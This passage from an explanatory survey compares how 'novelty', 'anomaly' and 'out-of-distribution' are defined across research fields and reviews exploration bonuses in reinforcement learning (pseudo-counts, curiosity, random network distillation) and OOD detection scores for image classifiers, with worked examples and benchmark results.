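Applying the borrowed term "semantic" to both a new class and a change in gravity suggests that they call for the same response, but they may not. A classifier given an input from a new class should decline to answer. When gravity changes, the agent still has the same actions, one of them is still the best, and the policy may even choose it.

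The definitions also describe changes to the environment, so they exclude the annex, which is unfamiliar to the robot even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. Despite its name, "generalized OOD detection" does not cover every unfamiliar situation.

### "Novelty" as a lasting change in the world

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use "novelty" in yet another sense, to mean a sudden, permanent change in what an agent observes or in how its environment responds. The change appears only after training, and the agent could not have anticipated it. A single bad sensor reading does not count because it is not permanent. Their examples include lava appearing in a simple grid world and cars becoming invisible in the video game *Freeway*. The agent may not encounter the change immediately, and where the outcomes of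 actions are already uncertain, it may take several actions for the change to become apparent.

This kind of novelty depends on the world rather than on the agent's records. In exploration research, the annex is novel until the robot has visited it often enough. Under Zollicoffer and colleagues' definition, it was never a novelty, because it was there all along. The lava is still a novelty under that definition after a hundred encounters, although by then it would be familiar by the standard of a visit counter that was still running.

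They describe novelty detection as a form of anomaly detection and want it to protect a deployed agent, though their title might suggest exploration. They compare their method, which checks observations against a learned model of the world, with a detector that Danesh and Fern presented as a way to detect OOD dynamics. To show that novelty detection has received little attention in reinforcement learning, they cite Müller and colleagues on anomaly detection and Nasvytis and colleagues on OOD detection. Novelty, anomaly and OOD detection all refer to much the same work here.

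### A new species, a smudged lens and changed gravity

Suppose a wildlife camera with a classifier for deer, foxes and badgers photographs a raccoon dog. Yang and colleagues would call this semantic shift. The task is novelty detection if the program only has to flag the picture, and open-set recognition or OOD detection if it must also keep classifying the known animals. If the camera uses CLIP, a biologist can make the picture in-distribution by adding "raccoon dog" to the list of class names, or make every fox OOD by deleting "fox", without retraining the model.

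Suppose a raccoon dog is beside the path of a delivery robot whose lens is fine and whose wheels respond as usual. As long as the animal stays there, Nasvytis and colleagues' definitions hardly apply, even though a new class is the standard example of a semantic anomaly in image classification. If the animal sits down in the path, the action "drive on" has a new effect, so the dynamics have arguably changed.

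The right response to a smudged lens depends on the application. Most researchers in OOD detection would want a wildlife camera's classifier to label a fox correctly despite the smudge, and would count a warning as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject anything that departs from its training data. Nasvytis and colleagues class a smudge on a delivery robot's lens as a sensory anomaly. Zollicoffer and colleagues class it as a novelty if it lasts, but not a raindrop that blurs one frame. It is unclear whether a smudge that a technician wipes off after an hour lasts long enough to count. Chandola and colleagues would probably call the smudge an anomaly, since nobody wants a dirty lens to become part of the model of normal data.

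Gravity is the hardest of the three to fit into terms made for classifiers. In Cartpole, a standard exercise, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. If gravity becomes stronger, the first image afterwards looks like any other. The distribution of images changes only once the pole spends time at different angles, and that change may be slight if the policy copes well. A detector that follows Yang and colleagues' rule for games and checks only the inputs could therefore miss the change in gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues' definition applies immediately, because every push now has a slightly different result.

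Chandola and colleagues call this a "contextual anomaly". A temperature of 35°F is normal in winter but strange in summer. Similarly, the angle of the pole may be ordinary in itself but strange after that particular push. Whether it counts as strange also depends on the reference data. If the training simulator had varied gravity between runs, the same change could be in-distribution.

### Identifying the task without the name

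The answers to five questions describe a detector's task more reliably than its name does.

1. What does the system compare a new case with? It may be a checked training set, a heap of unfiltered data, a count of the agent's visits, a learned model of how the world responds, or a list of class names.
2. Does that reference change while the system is scoring new cases, and if so, does the classifier or policy learn from the same cases?
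3. What has to be new? A class, the appearance of a familiar thing, the effect of an action and a place the agent has never visited are all different targets. It also matters whether one odd reading is enough.
4. What must the system go on doing with familiar cases? A classifier may have to name them and a robot may have to keep delivering parcels, or the detector may have no other duty.
5. Does the system use the score to seek out its next data?

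The fifth question distinguishes exploration from the other tasks. Open-world recognition also learns from what it detects, but it can do so with whatever data arrives. The answer is yes for the curiosity learning that Pang and colleagues describe, since the agent earns its bonus during training and uses it to decide where to go. Zollicoffer and colleagues' detector gets a no. Despite the paper's title, it is an OOD alarm, because its reference is a model of the training environment, its target is a lasting change in observations or dynamics, and in their tests the agent learns nothing further after deployment.

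The second question is harder to answer for some of the systems they have in mind. They write that after an alarm, an operator might halt the agent and work out how to retrain it, or the agent might update its own policy while it keeps running. An agent that updates itself is deployed and learning at the same time, so its reference data have to change as its policy changes.

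## Rewarding novelty to drive exploration during training

A reinforcement learning agent improves by repeating actions that earned reward, so it can't improve this way until it finds a first reward. When rewards are sparse, meaning rare or far from the starting point, an agent that explores by acting at random may never find one, and so may learn nothing. An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from until it finds a reward.

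### Why random exploration fails

Suppose the warehouse robot has four actions and earns its only reward at the loading dock, which it can reach only by making 20 correct choices in a row. A robot that acts at random succeeds about once in $4^{20}$ (1.1 trillion) attempts. Most real tasks are easier, since several routes may lead to the dock and the robot can recover from a wrong turn, but the chance of success still falls quickly as the dock gets farther away.

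*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) tested an exploration bonus in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*. The agent saw only the screen and earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest. It started in a room 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route. A standard learning agent that explored with random actions scored 0%, and the same agent with the bonus scored 100%.

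*Montezuma's Revenge* starts as a milder case but gets harder. According to Burda and colleagues, a random agent picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. A long training run can therefore find the first reward by luck, but later rewards are hundreds of steps apart, with deadly traps in between.

Bonus methods train the agent on a sum of two rewards,

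$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t,$$

where $r^e_t$ is the task's own ("extrinsic") reward at time $t$, $r^i_t$ is the bonus (the "intrinsic" reward), and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus matters. The methods differ mainly in how they compute $r^i_t$.

### Counts, and estimates that replace them

Counting visits is the oldest approach and the one with the best theory. Bellemare and colleagues take as their model a method by Strehl and Littman (2008), which computes the value of a state $x$ as

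$$V(x) = \max_a \left[\hat R(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right] + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right].$$

Here $\hat R(x,a)$ is the average reward so far for action $a$ in state $x$, $x'$ is the next state, $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, a bonus in one place also raises the value of the places that lead to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 ten steps away still adds about 0.90 to the value of the current state. The robot can therefore plan a long trip to the annex, which random actions would almost never produce. Strehl and Littman's method also has a proven limit on how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible.

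Exact counts are of little use for camera images, since an agent seldom sees the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with an estimate that similar states share. They begin with a density model, a program that learns from the states seen so far and assigns a probability to any state. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of state $x$ before the agent sees it again, and $\rho'(x)$ the probability after the model has learned from one more sighting. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat N$ sightings of $x$ among $\hat n$ in total, these probabilities would be

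$$\rho(x) = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho'(x) = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

The model supplies $\rho$ and $\rho'$, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The first gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$. Substituting this into the second and multiplying out gives $\hat N(\rho' - \rho) = \rho(1 - \rho')$, so

$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,(1-\rho'(x))}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}.$$

The pseudo-count estimates how often the agent has seen an image, based on how much one more sighting raises the probability the model gives it. Suppose that probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012. The pseudo-count is then 4.9. If it rose only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count would be 99, since a smaller rise suggests a more familiar image. An image the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

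To check the estimate, Bellemare and colleagues used *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between 250,000 frames of waiting and 250,000 frames of walking up. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was close to zero on the first crossing, then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. It always stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, so the pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly. But they were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between the two positions' pseudo-counts was also wrong.

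That was good enough for exploration. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a new state and about 0.05 after one visit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents had scored close to zero, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

Pseudo-counts depend on how the density model learns. If seeing a state lowers the probability the model assigns to it, the pseudo-count is negative and the formula fails. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tried replacing the original simple model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images. It notes that the theory also needs the model to learn more slowly as data accumulate. If each sighting instead moved the state's probability 1% of the way to 1, so that $\rho' = 0.99\rho + 0.01$, the formula would reduce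 to $\hat N = 99\rho$, and no state could have a pseudo-count above 99, however long the agent trained.

### Classifiers that tell a new state from old ones

In *EX2*, Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017) train a classifier to distinguish one state from the states the agent has visited before, which avoids the need to model images. The method relies on new states being easier to tell apart than familiar ones. They call it a novelty detection algorithm for exploration, which is close to the older meaning of novelty detection, except that the result is used as a reward.

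For a state $x^*$, half the classifier's training examples are copies of $x^*$ and half are past states. If past states include $x^*$ with probability $P(x^*)$, the best possible classifier, shown $x^*$, gives the probability that it came from the first half as

$$D(x^*) = \frac{1}{1 + P(x^*)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(x^*) = \frac{1 - D(x^*)}{D(x^*)}.$$

A state that makes up a quarter of the past data gives $D = 0.8$, because the same state often appears under the other label. A state missing from the past data gives $D = 1$. Fu and colleagues can therefore compute $P(x^*)$ from the classifier's confidence, without a density model, and they use $-\log P(x^*)$ as the bonus.

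With images, a powerful classifier can separate almost any two frames, so every frame earns a high bonus. Fu and colleagues prevent this by adding noise to a compressed version of the image, so that the classifier can use only larger differences. Too much noise hides those differences too, and all the bonuses become the same. They also train one network to compare any two states, which avoids training a separate classifier for every state.

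The past states come from a queue that drops its oldest entries when full. This suits exploration because the agent may need to return to a place it has not visited for a long time. On a hard version of the *Doom* maze, the method scored 0.788, against 0.250 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 0.443 for the best earlier bonus tested. On two of three Atari games, *Freeway* and *Frostbite*, it scored slightly below a method that counts compressed images. The researchers attribute its better relative performance on *Doom* to the maze's more complicated first-person view, which is harder to model.

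### Curiosity as prediction error

Pseudo-counts and EX2 score states. Pathak and colleagues score transitions by training a model to predict what each action will do, with the error as the bonus. If $\phi(s_t)$ is a list of features that a network extracts from the state at time $t$, and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the model's prediction for the next state, the bonus is

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\right\rVert^2,$$

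where $\eta$ sets its scale. The error falls as the agent gains experience of similar transitions, so the bonus usually falls too.

The choice of features matters because some changes are unpredictable and irrelevant. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict every leaf's position, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels could keep watching the tree. They therefore train the features by predicting the agent's action from two consecutive states. The leaves don't help with that task, so training doesn't favor features that encode them.

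To test this, they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with action-based features still got a perfect score in the maze, while the one that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. When the agents started 350 steps from the vest, the action-based agent solved the maze in 66% of runs and the pixel-based one never did.

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching an unfamiliar state only after the agent has found one. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained with no other reward got through more than 30% of the first level, then reached a pit that it could cross only with a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. It kept falling in, so it had no evidence that the level continued on the other side.

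Fu and colleagues point out that the features also give the agent no way to notice new events unrelated to its actions. If a new machine started up beside the warehouse robot's path without affecting the robot's movements, the robot might earn no bonus for seeing it.

### The noisy TV

Even a perfect model cannot predict the outcome of a coin toss, so its prediction error stays large. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) shows that when transitions are random, the expected bonus under a perfect model equals the transition's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The agent therefore seeks the most random transitions it can find. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of a television showing static.

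The study tested the thought experiment with agents that had to find a goal in a nine-room maze. They never found it without a bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with a prediction-error bonus. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. Action-based features did not solve the problem because they are trained to represent what the agent's actions affect, which now included the TV.

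The problem went unnoticed in the study's ordinary games, but Burda and colleagues found an example in their later work on random network distillation. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a prediction-error bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Near the boundary between the rooms, the model therefore could not predict which room would appear next, so the doorway had the same effect as a noisy TV.

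One remedy is to compare several models with each other instead of with the outcome. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models $f_1,\dots,f_5$ from different random starting points and on different samples of the agent's data. The bonus is the variance of their predictions,

$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left\lVert f_j(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t,a_t)\right\rVert^2,$$

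where $\bar f$ is their average. Suppose a TV pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With enough data, every model predicts 0.5. The squared prediction error is still 0.25 every time, but the models agree, so the bonus is zero. They still disagree about an aisle that none of them has learned from.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tested this with handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error bonus stayed higher for the 1s even after training converged, whereas the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement also worked better than prediction error in the maze with the TV, and about equally well without the TV. The disagreement bonus takes time to work, though, because models that have seen little of the TV still make different predictions about it. It also requires several models instead of one.

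*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) trains a network to predict both the next state and how much the outcome will vary. The bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. For the flickering pixel, this would be 0.25 minus 0.25, or zero. However, the agent still favours random transitions until it has learned the variance.

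The earliest remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Static then earns no reward, because the agent can't get better at predicting it. This improvement was hard to measure without a lot of computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses a second network to estimate the prediction model's error before its latest update. The bonus is the logarithm of this estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. In the digit test, the bonus reached zero for both random and predictable transitions after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the method that subtracts the variance.

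They also compared bonuses on MountainCar, a simple task with a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Coverage is the share of 100 regions, defined by the car's position and speed, that the agent visited.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
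| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The action-based features lost the most, as expected from the experiment with the TV and its remote control. Rewarding improvement was the most robust, but it explored less than disagreement when there was no noise. Its lead under noise is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

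### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues presented random network distillation (RND) later in 2018. It keeps prediction error as the bonus but replaces the thing the agent has to predict. As described earlier, a predictor network learns to copy a target network whose random weights stay fixed. For an observation $x$, the target's output $f(x)$ and the prediction $\hat f(x)$ are both lists of $k$ numbers with no meaning in themselves. The bonus is the squared error,

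$$r^i = \left\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

Burda and colleagues list four possible causes of prediction error: the predictor has seen too few similar examples, the target is random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity to predict the target, or training fails to find a good predictor that exists. Only the lack of examples is a good reason to explore. In RND the target is never random, because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation, and a suitably designed predictor is capable of matching that output. Training failures can still affect the bonus.

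In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target network perfectly on every input, which would eliminate the bonus everywhere. Ordinary training did not produce such a predictor in a test on handwritten digits.

#### Scaling the inputs and the bonus

The target network's weights never change, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. If that scale is wrong, its outputs may hardly differ from one observation to the next. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each input, divide by the running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They initialize these statistics by running a random agent for a few steps before training.

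#### Separate estimates for reward and bonus

An agent needs to estimate the future reward that follows from each state. RND's policy network makes two such estimates, $V_E$ for the game's reward and $V_I$ for the bonus, and adds them,

$$V = V_E + V_I.$$

Estimating the two rewards separately makes it possible to handle the end of a game differently for each. The estimate of future game reward stops when the agent loses its last life. If it continued into the next game, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The bonus estimate does continue into the next game, because an unfamiliar room is still worth finding on a later attempt. If it stopped too, the risk of ending the game might make the agent too cautious to try a difficult jump.

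The two estimates can also use different discount factors. The best results came from 0.999 for the game reward and 0.99 for the bonus, so the agent planned further ahead for points than for novelty. When neither estimate counted rewards past the end of a game, using two was no better than using one, so the benefit came from being able to treat the two rewards differently.

#### Results on Atari games

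The main comparison used six games with sparse rewards. PPO is the standard learning algorithm that RND builds on. The "dynamics bonus" agent is similar to RND, but it predicts the next observation's random features from the current observation and action.

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Dynamics bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
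| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND became famous for its result on *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to its developers, it was the first method to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run visited all 24, passed the level once and scored 17,500. Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms. But RND made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and neither RND nor PPO found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

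The bonus helped with short sequences of decisions, such as how to get past an obstacle, but not with long plans. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must open two final doors. The level has four single-use keys and six doors. The other four doors are easier to reach and give an immediate reward, so the agent has to save two keys for the final doors. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small, and the agent rarely discovered the solution.

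Once the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often stayed near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments still earn a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

### What came after RND

By 2022, RND was a standard baseline for newer methods. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) trains a model to predict its internal representation of what comes next, and uses the prediction error both to train the model and to reward the agent. It outperformed RND and the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues on the ten Atari games hardest to explore.

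A noisy TV can also distract RND, even though RND's target is fixed. The target always gives the same output for a given picture, but the predictor may not have learned that output for a random picture. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy TV in one room of a small grid world and compared a PPO agent using RND with an agent that learns to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the TV room, but its success rate fell only slightly more, by about 11% compared with 8% for the other agent.

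Another weakness is that RND's bonus has no fixed relation to the number of visits. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, trained RND on a small set of states and found that states with equal numbers of visits received quite different bonuses. Their method, RDD, makes the target random on purpose. Each time the agent visits state $s$, the target is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The predictor's best answer after $n$ visits is the average of the $n$ draws, and the average of $n$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Its expected squared distance from the known mean is therefore

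$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat f(s) - \mu(s)\right)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The bonus is this squared distance, averaged over the network's outputs. It behaves like a visit count, although the program doesn't count visits. If $\sigma^2$ is zero, the method is ordinary RND.

The formula assumes that the predictor always gives the best answer for each state. A real network learns gradually and treats similar states alike, which adds error. The bonus also shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Kolter and Ng's proof about bonuses that shrink this fast applies to exact counts, so a more accurate count does not by itself guarantee better exploration.

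Fang and colleagues tested RDD on four Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs for each. RDD scored 8,238 to RND's 5,494 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and 11,223 to 3,318 in *Private Eye*. At pushing an object with a robot arm, RDD scored 191.7 and RND scored zero. In *Gravitar*, an earlier extension of RND with several random targets beat RDD, 3,875 to 3,342.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. RND's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* was far below the 8,152 in the original RND paper, which used a different training set-up. RDD's score is almost the same as that older figure. Several results, including RND's 5,494.3, are also reported with a standard error of 0.0, which is hard to believe for five separate runs.

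### Rare answers from a language model

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems can face the same difficulty as the robot. It writes a long solution, a program checks the final answer, and the model gets a reward only if the answer is right. If it always makes the same mistake on a problem, it gets no reward to learn from.

Counting whole solutions would be as useless as counting camera images, since two long texts are almost never identical, but final answers do repeat. Suppose the model tries a problem 64 times and answers 12 on 60 attempts, 15 on three and 18 on one. A bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ would be 0.13 for another 12, 0.58 for another 15 and 1 for another 18. If 12 is wrong, the bonus encourages the model to try something else.

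But there are endless wrong answers, so the model could keep earning the bonus by producing new ones without getting any closer to the solution, like an agent with the TV's remote control. Counting answers limits this only if the bonus stays small compared with the reward for a correct answer. A bonus for different methods among correct solutions would avoid the problem, but it would not help until the model had found a correct solution.

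### What the experiments measure

Most of these experiments report the agent's score, how often it reached a goal, or how many places it visited. These are sensible measures of exploration, but they don't show how accurately the bonus separates unfamiliar situations from familiar ones.

Suppose the loading dock is at the end of the annex. A faulty novelty score gives 1 to the annex, 0 to another room the robot has never visited, and 0.1 to each of two familiar places. The bonus leads the robot to the annex, where it finds the dock and earns the full reward. But the score's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar places is 0.5, no better than chance, because the other new room scores below both familiar places. The reward doesn't reflect this error because the robot didn't need to visit that room.

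Many other parts of the system also affect the reward. With one type of policy network, RND's average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from 7,570 with 32 parallel copies of the game to 10,070 with 1,024. The bonus had the same design in both versions, but the larger one learned from far more experience. Comparing two complete agents therefore can't show which has the better novelty score unless everything else is equal.

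Games may also make the bonus look more effective than it is. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trained agents without any game reward and found that they often scored well. In *Breakout*, for example, breaking bricks earns points and also produces more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. The study suggests that game designers tend to put rewards where novelty is. It calls the game score only a proxy for exploration, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random ones.

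A bonus needs some connection with the agent's experience, but the connection can be loose. When Pathak and colleagues replaced their curiosity bonus with random numbers, none of the agents reached the vest. However, Burda and colleagues cite work in which the error in predicting a constant zero served as a useful bonus. In *Freeway*, pseudo-counts far below the real counts still helped agents explore.

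Coverage can also be misleading. In the grid world with the noisy TV, the TV's changing display increased the number of distinct states to 371, many of which differed only in what was on the TV. The RND agent visited 91% of the states and the goal-seeking agent visited 36%, but this gap doesn't necessarily mean that RND explored more of the grid.

The *Freeway* experiment comes closest to testing a score directly, because it compares pseudo-counts with real visits. But both positions belonged to the game the density model was learning from. Testing whether the score detects distribution shift would have required freezing the model and showing it both ordinary frames it had not seen and altered ones, such as frames with a faulty display or different traffic.

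## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to an image classifier

Researchers regularly test novelty scores for image classifiers by training a classifier, freezing it, showing it a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar images, and measuring how well the score separates the two. They seldom test exploration bonuses this way. Novelty scores for classifiers separate the images well when the unfamiliar ones look nothing like the training classes, and much worse when they look similar.

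### The standard test

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version of the test. In its smallest form, the classifier is trained on the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. It then receives 9,000 new photographs from those classes, mixed with images from other collections. The detector has to score each image without a label showing which collection it came from.

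Near-OOD images resemble the training classes. For CIFAR-10, they are photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, while far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 2,500 images from the other collections because they showed things that CIFAR-10's own classes cover. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, they found resemblance too hard to judge, so they assigned collections to the near group if detectors did badly on them. Near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K are therefore harder to detect partly by definition.

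The benchmark reports the AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary images the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. Other researchers count ordinary images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones.

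These two numbers can be very different. Suppose 90 of 100 ordinary images score 0.1, the other ten score 0.9, and every OOD image scores 0.5. A threshold just below 0.5 catches all the OOD images and flags ten ordinary ones, so the first kind of FPR95 is 10%. Accepting at least 95 ordinary images requires a threshold above 0.9, which misses every OOD image, so the second kind is 100%. The AUROC is 0.9 under both conventions.

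### Three early scores

A classifier's last layer gives each class $c$ a number called a logit, $f_c(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these probabilities as a baseline for detection. The lower it is, the more novel the image. Liu and colleagues followed in 2020 with the energy score, which Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write as

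$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

A higher energy means a more novel image. Suppose the food app knows only pizza, ramen and salad, and its network produces these logits.

| Photograph | Logits for pizza, ramen, salad | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pizza | 8, 4, 3 | 0.976 | −8.02 |
| A selfie | 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | −3.02 |
| A plate of pizza and salad | 8, 2, 8 | 0.499 | −8.69 |

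Each of the selfie's logits is five lower than the pizza's corresponding logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the two photographs the same probability. The energy score also depends on the size of the logits, and it ranks the selfie as the most novel of the three. Softmax ranks the mixed plate as the most novel, although both foods on it are familiar. I chose these logits to make the two scores disagree, and a real selfie may well get high logits.

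Lee and colleagues' score of 2018 uses the features from the layer before the logits. If $z(x)$ is an image's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance relative to the usual spread. If the features are uncorrelated and one has a variance of 4, a difference of two units from the class average in that feature adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score. If the variance is 0.25, the same difference adds 16.

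### How the scores compare now

Zhang and colleagues compared the three scores on the same trained networks. The table gives the average AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Training classes | Softmax, near / far | Mahalanobis, near / far | Energy, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.876 / 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.809 / 0.798 |
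| ImageNet-1K | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.554 / 0.743 | 0.759 / 0.895 |

Energy and softmax performed about equally well on near-OOD images, but energy did better on far-OOD ones. Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. None of the roughly 40 methods in the benchmark performed best in every case. ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's internal activations, scored 0.957 on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than plain softmax on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

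Later work improved detection with Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traced the method's uneven results to large differences in the length of the feature vectors. Scaling every vector to length one largely solved the problem, and the paper reports better detection across the networks and OOD collections it covers. Lee and Kang's *Dataset identity, not novelty* (2026) improved on the *Mahalanobis++* score for 16 of 17 networks by also accounting for how much an image's distances to the different classes vary.

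Higher classification accuracy doesn't necessarily improve OOD detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Average detection performance improved with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly. Some of the training techniques that raise accuracy further, such as blending two photographs into one, also compress the features, so ordinary and OOD images overlap more. No detector was best for every version.

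This variation may be predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured how tightly a network's features cluster by class and used this to shortlist detectors, without any OOD images for that network. They learned the rule on one type of network and applied it to another. The gap to the best available detector was 55–80% smaller for the best detector on the shortlist than for the strongest single fixed choice. This comparison favors the shortlist, because a user would still have to pick the right detector from it.

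Near-OOD images remain difficult for newer models. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, a hand-picked near-OOD collection. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the detector separated handwritten digits perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.918 on the objects in CIFAR-100.

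Detectors also tend to flag images of familiar classes that look unusual. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures of the ImageNet-1K classes to the ordinary images, the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A food app with this detector might reject a photo of a pizza taken by candlelight, even though its classifier could label the pizza correctly.

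### Why unfamiliar images can get a higher likelihood

A generative model learns from images without labels and gives any image $x$ a probability density, $p(x)$, called its likelihood. A detector that flags low-likelihood images as novel can miss images unlike the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. Jaziri and colleagues attribute such errors to the likelihood's sensitivity to low-level statistics such as contrast.

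Even a perfect density model can make this mistake. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the training images these numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has learned this exactly. Then

$$\log p(x) = C - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2,$$

where $C$ is the same for every image. In a training image the squares add up to about 3,072, so the second term is about −1,536. Now take new images with half the contrast, whose numbers have a variance of 0.25. Their squares add up to about 768, which makes the term about −384. Practically every new image gets a higher density than every training image, and a novelty score of $-\log p(x)$ has an AUROC close to 0.

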